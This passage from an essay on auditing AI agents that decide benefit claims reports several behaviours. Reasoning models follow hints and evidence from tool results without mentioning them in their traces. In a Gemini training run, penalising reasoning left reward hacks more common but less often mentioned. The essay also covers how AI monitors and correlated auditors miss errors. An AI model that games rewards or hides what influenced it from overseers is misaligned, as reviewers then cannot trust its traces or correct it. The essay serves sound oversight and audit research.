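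Other details of the test can also affect the measured rate. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the Anthropic figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a changed version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could have contributed. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the trace to acknowledge. An agency that buys an agent with an advertised faithfulness rate should therefore ask which hints, model version and judge were used to measure it.

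The consistency hint had the lowest rate, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, and is also the hint most like something in a benefits file. If the warehouse worker's file contains the refusal of an application made two years ago, the agent might lean towards refusing again but discuss only the medical evidence in its trace.

### The trace and the visible answer

Reasoning models write a trace and then the answer that the user sees. The reasons in the disability agent's refusal notice would come from the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had followed a hint, and searched both the trace and the answer for words connected with that hint.

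| | Hint words in the answer | No hint words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint words in the trace** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **No hint words in the trace** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An auditor who had only the answers would have found no sign of the hint in 67% of these cases, compared with 12% for an auditor who also had the traces. This is a strong reason to store the trace, even though it may be incomplete. However, some commercial providers release only a summary, so an agency may not have the full text to store.

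GPT-OSS-120B used hint words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers, whereas Qwen3.5-27B used them in the trace but not the answer in 20% of cases.

*Lie to Me* interprets a similar gap as systematic suppression, which goes further than the evidence. The prompt told the models to select one option, so a short answer with no explanation counts as an omission. The search terms also included common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation". Traces often run to thousands of words, so some will contain these terms for unrelated reasons. A refusal notice has to give reasons, so an agency would need to repeat the comparison on its own notices. Young suggests that the gap comes from training that rewards only the final answer, and does not treat it as intentional deception.

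### Influences that arrive in documents

In most of these experiments, the hint is part of the user's question. An agent that decides claims gets most of its information by opening files, and influences from files are less likely to appear in the trace.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave each model a question on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or a tool result. It was either a plain summary, such as "the user is conservative", or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's view.

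Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the user's preference, depending on the condition. The researchers then checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, and less often for raw material than for summaries. The first difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

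If $f$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $v$ is the share of those whose trace records the decision to do so, the share of all answers that follow it silently is

$$u = f(1 - v)$$

With $f = 0.5$ and $v = 0.4$, for example, 30% of all answers would follow the preference with no record of the decision.

Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed the gap between messages and tools for only 7 of the 15 models, sometimes by making silent influence more common in the message condition. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

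An agency might also use one model to check another's traces. When Gema and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6-Luna as the checker, reading the trace helped it detect tailored answers only when the evidence was in the user's message.

These tests concern opinions, and the researchers wrote the tool call instead of letting the model choose it. But a benefits file can easily contain similar material. If the agent opens an email thread in which a supervisor complains that the office approves too many back claims, the auditor should not expect to find the complaint mentioned in the trace.

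### When the trace matters to the answer

A trace can be unfaithful by omitting an influence, but also by including reasoning that the model did not need. Jia and Mu (2026) tested for the second kind in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took correct answers with at least three steps of reasoning, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer without commenting on the error, the altered step had not determined the result. If the model followed the false step to a wrong answer, the written reasoning was affecting the outcome.

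The results depended heavily on task difficulty. Gemma-2-9B's continuations ended in a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On school mathematics, the model silently ignored the false step 94.5% of the time.

The mathematics tests altered numbers, while most of the other tests altered sentences, so part of this difference could have come from the type of alteration. Jia and Mu checked this by altering numbers in harder arithmetic problems, where 64.5% of answers were wrong. Difficulty was the main factor. The evidence comes from only three small models, though, and in the one trained specifically to reason, false steps led to wrong answers much less often at every level of difficulty.

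For benefits, this suggests that traces are weakest as evidence in routine claims, which an agency is also most likely to leave to an agent. They should be more informative for difficult claims, where the agent has to work through conflicting reports. Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often the model is right, so a better model may turn difficult claims into easy ones. Upgrading the agent could then make its decisions more accurate but its traces less informative.

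METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a related argument in defence of traces in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It accepts that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value, but argues that most safety work doesn't need a complete account of the model's thinking. It compares the trace to a scratchpad, which a model uses when a task needs memory or planning. Someone monitoring a model for dangerous plans may only need the trace to contain the parts of a plan that the model has to write down.

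This is a good argument for monitoring, but it applies only partly to benefit decisions. An earlier refusal or a supervisor's email can sway an agent without any reasoning in a scratchpad. Those influences are simple, like the hints that models follow without mentioning them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint experiment. It argues that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because nobody can expect a step-by-step text to capture everything in a model's internal computation. The distinction is fair, and an incomplete trace may still report real reasons. But if the missing reason is the one that decided the case, a claimant can't learn it from the trace.

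Even a perfectly faithful trace would not show that the decision was right. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how far models' predictions depended on earlier text that their stated reasoning did not use. Across mathematical problems and questions that require combining several facts, this dependence was only weakly or inconsistently associated with whether the answer was correct. It was consistently associated with greater uncertainty, so an unfaithful trace might still help an auditor choose which files to open.

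### What happens when training penalises the trace

An agency that finds improper reasoning in its agent's traces may want to train the agent to stop. A case at Google suggests that this can remove the evidence without stopping the conduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for "reward hacks", ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

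*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from the company's full safety report. During training, language about such hacks became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled.

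Someone who read only the traces would have concluded that the training was working. In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, language about hacks stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although both figures come from small-scale training and not from a model that Google released. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the report, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

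Suppose some of the disability agent's traces contain the sentence "claimants with back pain often exaggerate". If the agency penalises the agent for writing this, the agent may stop writing it but still discount back pain. The agency would do better to penalise wrong refusals rather than the content of the traces, so that an auditor can still use the traces to check whether the problem remains.

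### Rerunning the case with one fact changed

An auditor can also test what drives the agent's decisions without relying on the trace, by adapting the first three steps of the hint experiment to a real file.

Suppose the trace cites the consultant's report, but the auditor suspects that the agent refused the warehouse worker because the file contains an earlier refusal. The auditor restores the file as it was on the day of the decision and runs the agent 20 times, then removes only the earlier refusal and runs it another 20 times. The auditor repeats the runs because the agent may give different results on the same file.

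If the agent refuses the claim in 18 of the 20 original runs and in 9 of the 20 altered ones, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta = 0.90 - 0.45 = 0.45$$

with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{20} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{20}} \approx 0.13$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 70 percentage points, so the earlier refusal almost certainly affects the decision, even if it appears in none of the traces. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more runs. If the rates were 90% and 85%, the auditor would need well over 300 runs of each version before the interval excluded zero. Removing earlier refusals from several hundred different files may be more useful, and would also show whether the agent generally tends to repeat them.

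Which fact to change depends on what the reviewer suspects. Changing an irrelevant fact, such as the claimant's name, tests for improper influences. Adding relevant evidence, such as a scan showing further damage, tests whether the agent responds to it. Removing the consultant's report tests whether the decision depended on the reason the agent gave.

A cited reason can fail this last test and still have influenced the decision. If two reports each justify a refusal, the agent will still refuse the claim when the auditor removes only one, so the auditor has to remove both. The auditor must also keep the altered file consistent. If the auditor changes the claimant's age but not the date of birth, the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the age.

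#### What the record must contain

A rerun needs a more complete record than most other checks:

- the full text of everything the agent read, including what each tool returned, because outside databases change
- the agent's instructions, the definitions of its tools and anything it had stored from earlier cases
- the exact version of the model
- the settings, including the temperature (which controls how much randomness there is in the output), any random seed and any limit on the length of the reasoning

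The fingerprints that Ojewale and colleagues' library stores for individual requests are therefore not enough.

Recording the model's name may not be enough to make a rerun possible either. Young stored the model's name, the provider, the time and the length of every response, and still could not rule out that the hosted DeepSeek-R1 had changed since the Anthropic test. To keep reruns possible for the full four years in which it can reopen a decision for good cause, the Social Security Administration would need either its own copy of the model or a provider's commitment to keep the same version available.

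Even a perfect record covers only the original run. If the altered file leads the agent to consult a database it did not consult the first time, the auditor has no stored reply to use and must either query the current database or invent a plausible reply. Either choice could affect the result.

#### What a rerun can't find

Reruns can estimate how the agent tends to treat a file, but they cannot recover what happened in the original run. If the agent refuses the claim in 90% of runs when the file includes the earlier refusal and in 45% when it doesn't, the original run might still have ended in a refusal without the earlier one.

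The auditor must also think of the right fact to change. Barez and colleagues list three kinds of unfaithfulness, only one of which requires changing the input to detect. This test can expose a bias that the model covers with a plausible argument. A careful reader can find a silently corrected error from the trace alone, because its steps contradict each other.

Hidden shortcuts are especially hard to detect because the recorded reasoning can be coherent and the answer correct. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who examined its internal activity found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the ordinary method of adding digits and carrying. Finding such a shortcut requires access to the model's internals, which an agency that rents a commercial model is unlikely to have.

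### The law on reasons given later

People can also give reasons that did not produce their decisions, especially after someone challenges the result. Courts have dealt with this mainly by holding officials to the reasons they gave when they made the decision.

The leading American case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company benefit from shares they had bought during its reorganisation. It based the refusal on principles from earlier court decisions, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court held that it could uphold the order only on the grounds the commission had acted on. The commission reconsidered, reached the same result for reasons based on its own experience and the statute, and won when the case returned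 to the Court in 1947.

American courts apply the same principle to Social Security cases. A court reviews the reasons in the agency's final decision and does not uphold a refusal on better reasons that the agency's lawyers think of later. This protection would come late for the warehouse worker, because the agency decides the claim afresh at reconsideration and again at the hearing before an administrative law judge, and can replace the agent's reasons at either stage.

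English law is slightly more flexible. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a council had refused to house a family on the ground that they had made themselves homeless intentionally. When the applicant challenged the refusal, a council officer gave evidence of reasons that differed from those in the decision letter. The Court of Appeal quashed the refusal. It said a court may accept later evidence that clarifies the original reasons and, in exceptional cases, evidence that corrects or adds to them, such as when the letter left out a word by mistake. But an authority should not normally be allowed to use later evidence to replace its reasons with different ones.

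Both rules would count against an agency that asked its agent to explain the refusal months later. The model's explanation would be fluent, but the model would have to rely on whatever the agency had stored, just as an outsider would. The original trace is better evidence because it existed before anyone challenged the decision.

Recording reasons at the time of a decision is a useful safeguard with human officials, who have less to defend before a dispute begins, but a weaker one with language models. In the hint experiments, models wrote every trace when they answered, and many traces still omitted the hint.

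The American rule also concerns the grounds an agency stated, not the psychology of its officials. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that courts should not examine the thinking behind an official's decision. An auditor can investigate an AI agent much further by having it decide the same case 20 times with one fact changed, which nobody can make an official do.

#### The European right to an explanation

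On 27 February 2025, the European Union's Court of Justice came closer to requiring a faithful explanation in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

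The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Rerunning the system with one fact changed can establish this. A raw reasoning trace would probably be a poor substitute, because it can be very long and may not describe what the system did. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

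Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

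Article 86 does not require the organisation to write the explanation at the time of the decision, or to test it against the system's behaviour. An office could therefore write a clear explanation from an unfaithful trace without knowing that the explanation was wrong. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, though not Article 86 itself, so the right to an explanation may have little practical effect on benefit decisions before December 2027.

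## How many wrong decisions does a later audit find?

Reading a claimant's medical reports or rerunning a claim takes time, so an agency will check only some of its agent's determinations this way. The number of errors it finds depends on which files it opens and how often the reviewer recognises a wrong determination.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Let $p$ be the share of determinations that are wrong and $n$ the number of files that an auditor picks at random. The sample contains no error only if all $n$ determinations are right, so the chance that it contains at least one error is

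$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of determinations are wrong, 100 checks have a 63% chance of including at least one error. But the reviewer also has to notice it. If a share $p$ of determinations are wrong and the reviewer recognises a share $r$ of errors, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ checks is $1-(1-pr)^n$. In the same example, a reviewer who recognises half of the errors has a 39% chance of finding one.

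| Wrong determinations | Errors the reviewer recognises | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 63% | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | All | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | Half | 5% | 5,990 |

Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that errors are rare. If a reviewer checks 100 decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 3% (at 95% confidence), or almost 6% if the reviewer recognises only half of the errors.

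Finding one error is also much easier than finding most of them. If the disability agent makes 10,000 determinations a year and 100 are wrong, a random sample of 100 files each year will contain one wrong determination on average. A reviewer who recognises half of the errors they see will find one about every two years. To find half of the 100 wrong determinations, the same reviewer would have to read all 10,000 files. The agency can use spot checks to estimate how often its agent is wrong, but almost all the affected claimants will still have the wrong determination.

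Errors may also cluster, because an agent tends to handle similar files in similar ways. Suppose all 100 wrong determinations come from 500 claims with handwritten medical forms, and the agent misreads one in five of these forms. A random sample of 100 files would include about five of these claims and one error, which is too few to show a pattern. If the auditor took all 100 files from the handwritten claims, about 20 would be wrong, and even the reviewer who misses half the errors would find about ten.

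A badly drawn sample can miss errors that cluster in time. Suppose the agent makes 100 determinations a day for 100 days, and a faulty update makes every determination wrong on one of those days. An auditor who picks 100 files at random from the whole period has an almost two in three chance of including an error, but one who saves effort by taking all the files from one randomly chosen day has a 1% chance.

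To target an audit, the auditor needs some idea of where the errors are. Departures from the reference structure, a new software version or an unusual type of claim can all suggest where to look. The auditor should still pick some files at random, to estimate the overall error rate and to catch errors nobody thought to look for.

### CatchBench: testing the auditors

The arithmetic does not supply $r$, so measuring it requires testing auditors on cases with known faults. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this kind on AI agents. The test has 72 entries, ranging from simple rule scanners to eleven language models, and covers three states of evidence: before a run (PRE), during it (LIVE) and after it (POST).

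| Evidence | Question | Cases | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRE: the agent's task and permissions | Which permissions does the task not need? | 1,187 configurations from six sources | 0.601 (flag everything) | 0.695 (language model) |
| LIVE: the first quarter of the run | Will the run fail? | 376 software-repair runs; 660 customer-service runs | 0.483; 0.498 (random) | 0.813; 0.642 (statistical model) |
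| POST: the finished run | Did the run fail? | The same runs | 0.483; 0.498 (random) | 0.819; 0.665 (the same statistical model) |
| POST: the finished run | Which step caused the failure? | 126 failed runs | 0.119 (random) | 0.452 (GPT-5.5) |

The scores measure different things. The permissions score is F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unnecessary permissions that the auditor flags. The score for predicting failure is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores about 0.5. The score for finding the failing step is the share of runs in which the auditor named the right step.

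Only the comparison between the first quarter of a run and the finished run isolates the effect of more evidence, because it keeps the runs, labels and auditors the same. Using the finished run instead raised the statistical model's score by only 0.006 on software repair and 0.023 on customer service. The customer-service runs, which involve airlines and shops, are closer to benefit claims than the software runs are. Even with the finished run, the model ranked only about two pairs in three correctly.

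This does not mean that a later audit adds almost nothing, because the statistical model never reads the text of a run. It uses only the run's length, the number of events of each type and the way steps depend on one another. On software repair, length alone was very informative because the failed runs were shorter. A flexible model of length alone scored 0.794 on the first quarter, and adding dependency information changed the score by only 0.005, which could easily be chance.

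Zhao and colleagues took the first quarter of each run's eventual length, so the size of the piece reveals how long the whole run will be, which a live monitor would not know. The test may therefore make early prediction look easier than it is and understate the value of waiting for the finished run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a good score at the one-quarter mark is not a usable alarm.

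#### Finding the step that went wrong

People had marked the decisive mistake in each of the 126 failed runs. GPT-5.5 identified that step in 45.2% of runs and included it among its top three candidates in 66.7%. The best method without a language model identified it in 21.1%. The researchers later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 outside the main benchmark, and these models identified the step in 45.2% to 50.0% of runs. Their top three candidates included it in 76% to 79% of runs, which would give a human auditor a useful shortlist.

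Changing the method of questioning rarely helped. When the researchers had the models search for the mistake by repeatedly halving the range of suspect steps, GPT-5.5's score fell slightly to 42.1% and Qwen3-32B's fell from 34.9% to 12.7%. When the same test was run twice on Claude Opus 5, it scored 45.2% both times but named different steps in 9 of the 126 cases.

These figures are not values of $r$. The models were told that every run had failed and only had to find the mistake, whereas an auditor who opens a refusal at random does not know whether it contains one. The runs were also short, with a median of ten steps. However, the models received at most 1,500 characters of each step, which truncated 268 of the 1,099 steps, so some of the missed mistakes may have been in the text that was cut.

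#### Labels that give the answer away

Zhao and colleagues found several faults in their own labels, and an agency that tests its auditors could easily repeat them. In one of the six sources of configurations, the permission the agent needed was always listed first. A rule that kept the first permission and flagged the rest got a perfect score without reading any of them. The scores for that source therefore reflect how the data was built.

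Two language models labelled the permissions in three of the other sources, and a permission was marked unnecessary only when both agreed. Neither model could therefore miss a permission with that label when it was tested. On the configurations that all the models had judged, the two labelling models scored 0.824 and 0.955, while an outside model that had no part in the labelling scored 0.703. The benchmark therefore reports results only for the outside model. In two sources, the labelling models agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5.

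The researchers also planted faults in real runs, for example by making a step depend on an outdated version of a file. A simple check for traces of the editing found all 188 planted faults and raised no false alarms on the original runs, so Zhao and colleagues give the results on planted faults no weight as evidence about auditors. An agency could reasonably estimate $r$ by hiding wrong determinations among real ones and counting how many its reviewers catch, but only if nothing besides the errors makes the planted files look different.

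The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are. Half of the software-repair runs in the test had failed, whereas perhaps 1% of an agency's determinations are wrong. If a method flags 80% of wrong determinations and 20% of right ones, four in five of its flags would be correct at the test's failure rate, but only about one in 26 at the agency's error rate.

### Auditors that share the agent's mistakes

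An agency with few reviewers might have a second AI agent do the spot checks. If that agent uses the same model, it may misread the same forms. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it share with the agent? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
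|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent itself, which wrote the account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the agency pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after the system commits the record, but the provider could fabricate it beforehand |
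| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No learned component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced it |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, which are for control, shared components and evidence. Suppose the Social Security Administration's own quality team runs a second copy of the disability agent on the provider's ordinary logs. This audit gets a 0 for shared components and a 1 for each of the others, so its overall grade is 0. If a supplier will not disclose which model its auditor uses, the grade for shared components cannot be higher than 1.

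Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. If $n$ auditors make correlated mistakes, with an average correlation of $\rho$ between any two, they are worth this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5, this gives

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.5} = 1.8$$

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of auditors would provide no more information than two independent ones. The formula comes from survey sampling and also explains why the auditor who took 100 files from a single day failed. Those files were either all correct or all wrong, so their correlation was 1 and they counted as one file.

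Kohli (2026) provides direct evidence that language models make correlated mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

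A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, so an agency should not assume that unanimous approval by several models is almost certainly right.

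Kohli's task was not an audit. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the errors the models shared may therefore be defensible readings. Similar results on two other sets of sentences and a test of preferences make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of one dataset.

#### From correlation to missed errors

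Correlation between the auditor and the agent matters as well. If each goes wrong on a share $p$ of claims, the chance that both go wrong on the same claim is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Dividing by $p$ gives the share of the agent's errors that the auditor repeats. The rest are the errors it can recognise:

$$r = (1-p)(1-\rho)$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the auditor is right on 99% of claims overall but recognises only 49.5% of the agent's errors. That is almost the same rate as the reviewer in the earlier example, who had a 39% chance of finding any errors in 100 checks. An equally accurate auditor whose mistakes were independent of the agent's would recognise 99% of the errors and have a 63% chance of finding any in 100 checks.

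Using different suppliers does not guarantee that mistakes will be independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program written independently from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some cases are hard, and human reviewers may get the same ones wrong as the agent.

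#### Modelled detection rates

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would find. In their example, an agent checks invoices, and an internal team audits it using the provider's logs and a second agent from the same model family. This audit resembles the Social Security one above. In their model, it finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, counting only the types of fault that such logs can show. It finds none of the faults that ordinary logs cannot show, such as an operator rewriting the log afterwards.

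The 5.9% is calculated from assumptions rather than measured. It multiplies a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches the fault by a 60% chance that the internal team reports it. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the 60%, and derived the 9.9% from another assumption, that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause in common with the first agent. The result runs from 2.0% to 15.7% when the two assumptions vary within the range they consider plausible. They warn against using any of these figures as detection rates for a real system. The model also leaves out errors that the human team would find by itself.

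The comparison between audits is more useful than the individual figures. In the worst case among the four types of fault, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family finds 8.9% of wrong decisions, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with different models, an ordinary rule-checking program and strong evidence finds 51.6%. An agency that hires an outside auditor should therefore ask which model the auditor uses. The size of this gap also depends on assumptions, and it shrinks if the rule-checking program does not help with every type of fault.

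The model also shows that an audit can find more wrong decisions yet get a lower overall grade. The internal team finds 51.6% but has an overall grade of 1, below the 2 that Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest for high-risk systems. An audit with exactly 2 on every scale passes but finds only 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that the grade is unreliable as a threshold and want auditors to publish all three numbers. They also ask for the rate of false flags wherever someone has measured it, because the model has no penalty for false findings and an auditor that flagged every determination would look excellent.

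### Intact records that are only partial

A high grade for evidence means that few people could have altered the record, but the record may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company, Certisyn, that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and stored a fingerprint of what it found at each. It excluded 82 addresses because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint of such a reading is correct, and a hash chain would protect it, but it covers only the beginning of the page.

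The disability agent could have the same problem with a long medical file. If its software reads only the first 200 pages and the scan showing further damage is on page 310, the record may correctly show that the agent opened the file. The auditor would find a valid signature and no departure. An AI auditor that receives the file through the same software would also miss the scan, even if it uses a different model. This is why the highest grade for shared components requires a separate way of getting the data.

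Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the reading finished, which cases or items it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. Without this information, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what the system observed.

The list from which the auditor samples needs the same statement. If the agent's log omits claims that crashed halfway and went through a backup system, no number of checks on the logged claims will reveal the error rate among the omitted ones. The formula for $n$ spot checks assumes that every determination could be selected.

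### Reviewers who know what happened next

A human reviewer who audits a determination after it has taken effect may know that the claimant's health collapsed or that an appeal succeeded. This knowledge can lead to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. It can also lead to the related hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable after it has happened.

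Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether the outcome affects how reviewers judge care, using 112 anaesthesiologists. They wrote a second version of 21 cases in which a patient had suffered harm. The second version kept the care identical but made a temporary injury permanent or a permanent injury temporary. The anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

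Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. This is a very large effect for an audit, because the permanence of an injury has no bearing on whether the doctors acted properly.

Later experiments have found the same bias in other settings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated Baron and Hershey's 1988 experiment with 692 people instead of 20. Participants read about a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life but kills 8% of patients. They rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3. When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed.

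Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision lower when the operation failed. But most participants said that outcomes should count, and telling them to judge only the process might help, though the experiment did not test this.

Expertise seems to reduce the bias without removing it. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people accounts of hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation, and varied only what happened to the patient. On average, participants held staff more responsible when the patient died (3.25 out of 5) than when there was little or no harm (2.99), and considered an investigation more important (4.73 against 4.09). Among the 41 participants with expertise in patient safety, ten recommended punishment after a death and six after little or no harm, but these numbers are too small to measure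 the experts' bias precisely.

The bias can also move a judgement across a pass mark. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, with 5 or below counting as insufficient. They gave an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

If benefit reviewers behave the same way, they will be too harsh on refusals that ended visibly badly and too lenient on those that nobody contested. If the warehouse worker lets the deadline pass, the file shows no bad outcome. A reviewer who picks that file would then be less likely to recognise the error, so $r$ may be lowest for silent errors, which spot checks are supposed to find.

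A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers and having an independent panel assess the process in a structured way. A benefits auditor cannot ignore later evidence altogether, because a new scan may show that the claimant could not work on the day of the refusal. But the auditor can review the case in two stages. The auditor first reads the file as it stood on the day of the decision and records a verdict on how the agent handled it, and only then opens the later evidence and decides whether the result was right. Reliable dates in the audit record make the first stage possible, because software can use them to remove everything that arrived later.

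None of these experiments used an AI model as the reviewer, so they don't show whether AI auditors have the same bias. An agency could test this using the method of Caplan and colleagues, by giving an AI auditor two copies of the same file, only one of which ends with a successful appeal, and comparing its verdicts on the original refusal.

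## What can a later audit put right or deter?

When a reviewer finds that a decision was wrong, the agency can compensate the person affected, fix the system that made the error, and penalise whoever was responsible so that they and others take more care. An audit may achieve one of these and fail at the others.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked:

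1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported. If they differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. The claimant had 10 days to reply online, or 14 on paper. If no reply came in time, the agency's rules treated the claimant as having deliberately misled it.
3. A claimant who did reply could still end up with a fraud finding by ticking certain answers, even after stating that any mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent.
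4. MiDAS sent a demand for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, the agency took the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

Like Robodebt, MiDAS ran on fixed rules. The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every fraud finding from this period that the claimant had not appealed. It reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

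| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

(The figure of 93% that often appears in accounts of MiDAS comes from an earlier batch, in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).)

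Appeals had resolved only 4,955 findings from the same period, about 7% of the total. The review reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. This is very good evidence that a later audit can help people whom an appeals system misses, if the agency reopens every case rather than just a sample.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Many may therefore still have had to repay the benefits, though not the much larger penalty.

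### What people lost, and for how long

The agency said it would refund more than $20.8 million, about $470 per reversed finding. The average is low because in many cases the agency had not yet collected any of the penalty. Some people lost far more. Patti Jo Cahoo, a claimant in the federal case, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. She filed for bankruptcy in September 2016, and the agency issued a new decision on her case the following February. Kristen Mendyk lost $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between 2014 and 2016.

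Collection was also hard to stop. On 11 January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to suspend it. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency still took three more payments from the wages of Jason Doss, a Ford worker who had already lost more than $14,000.

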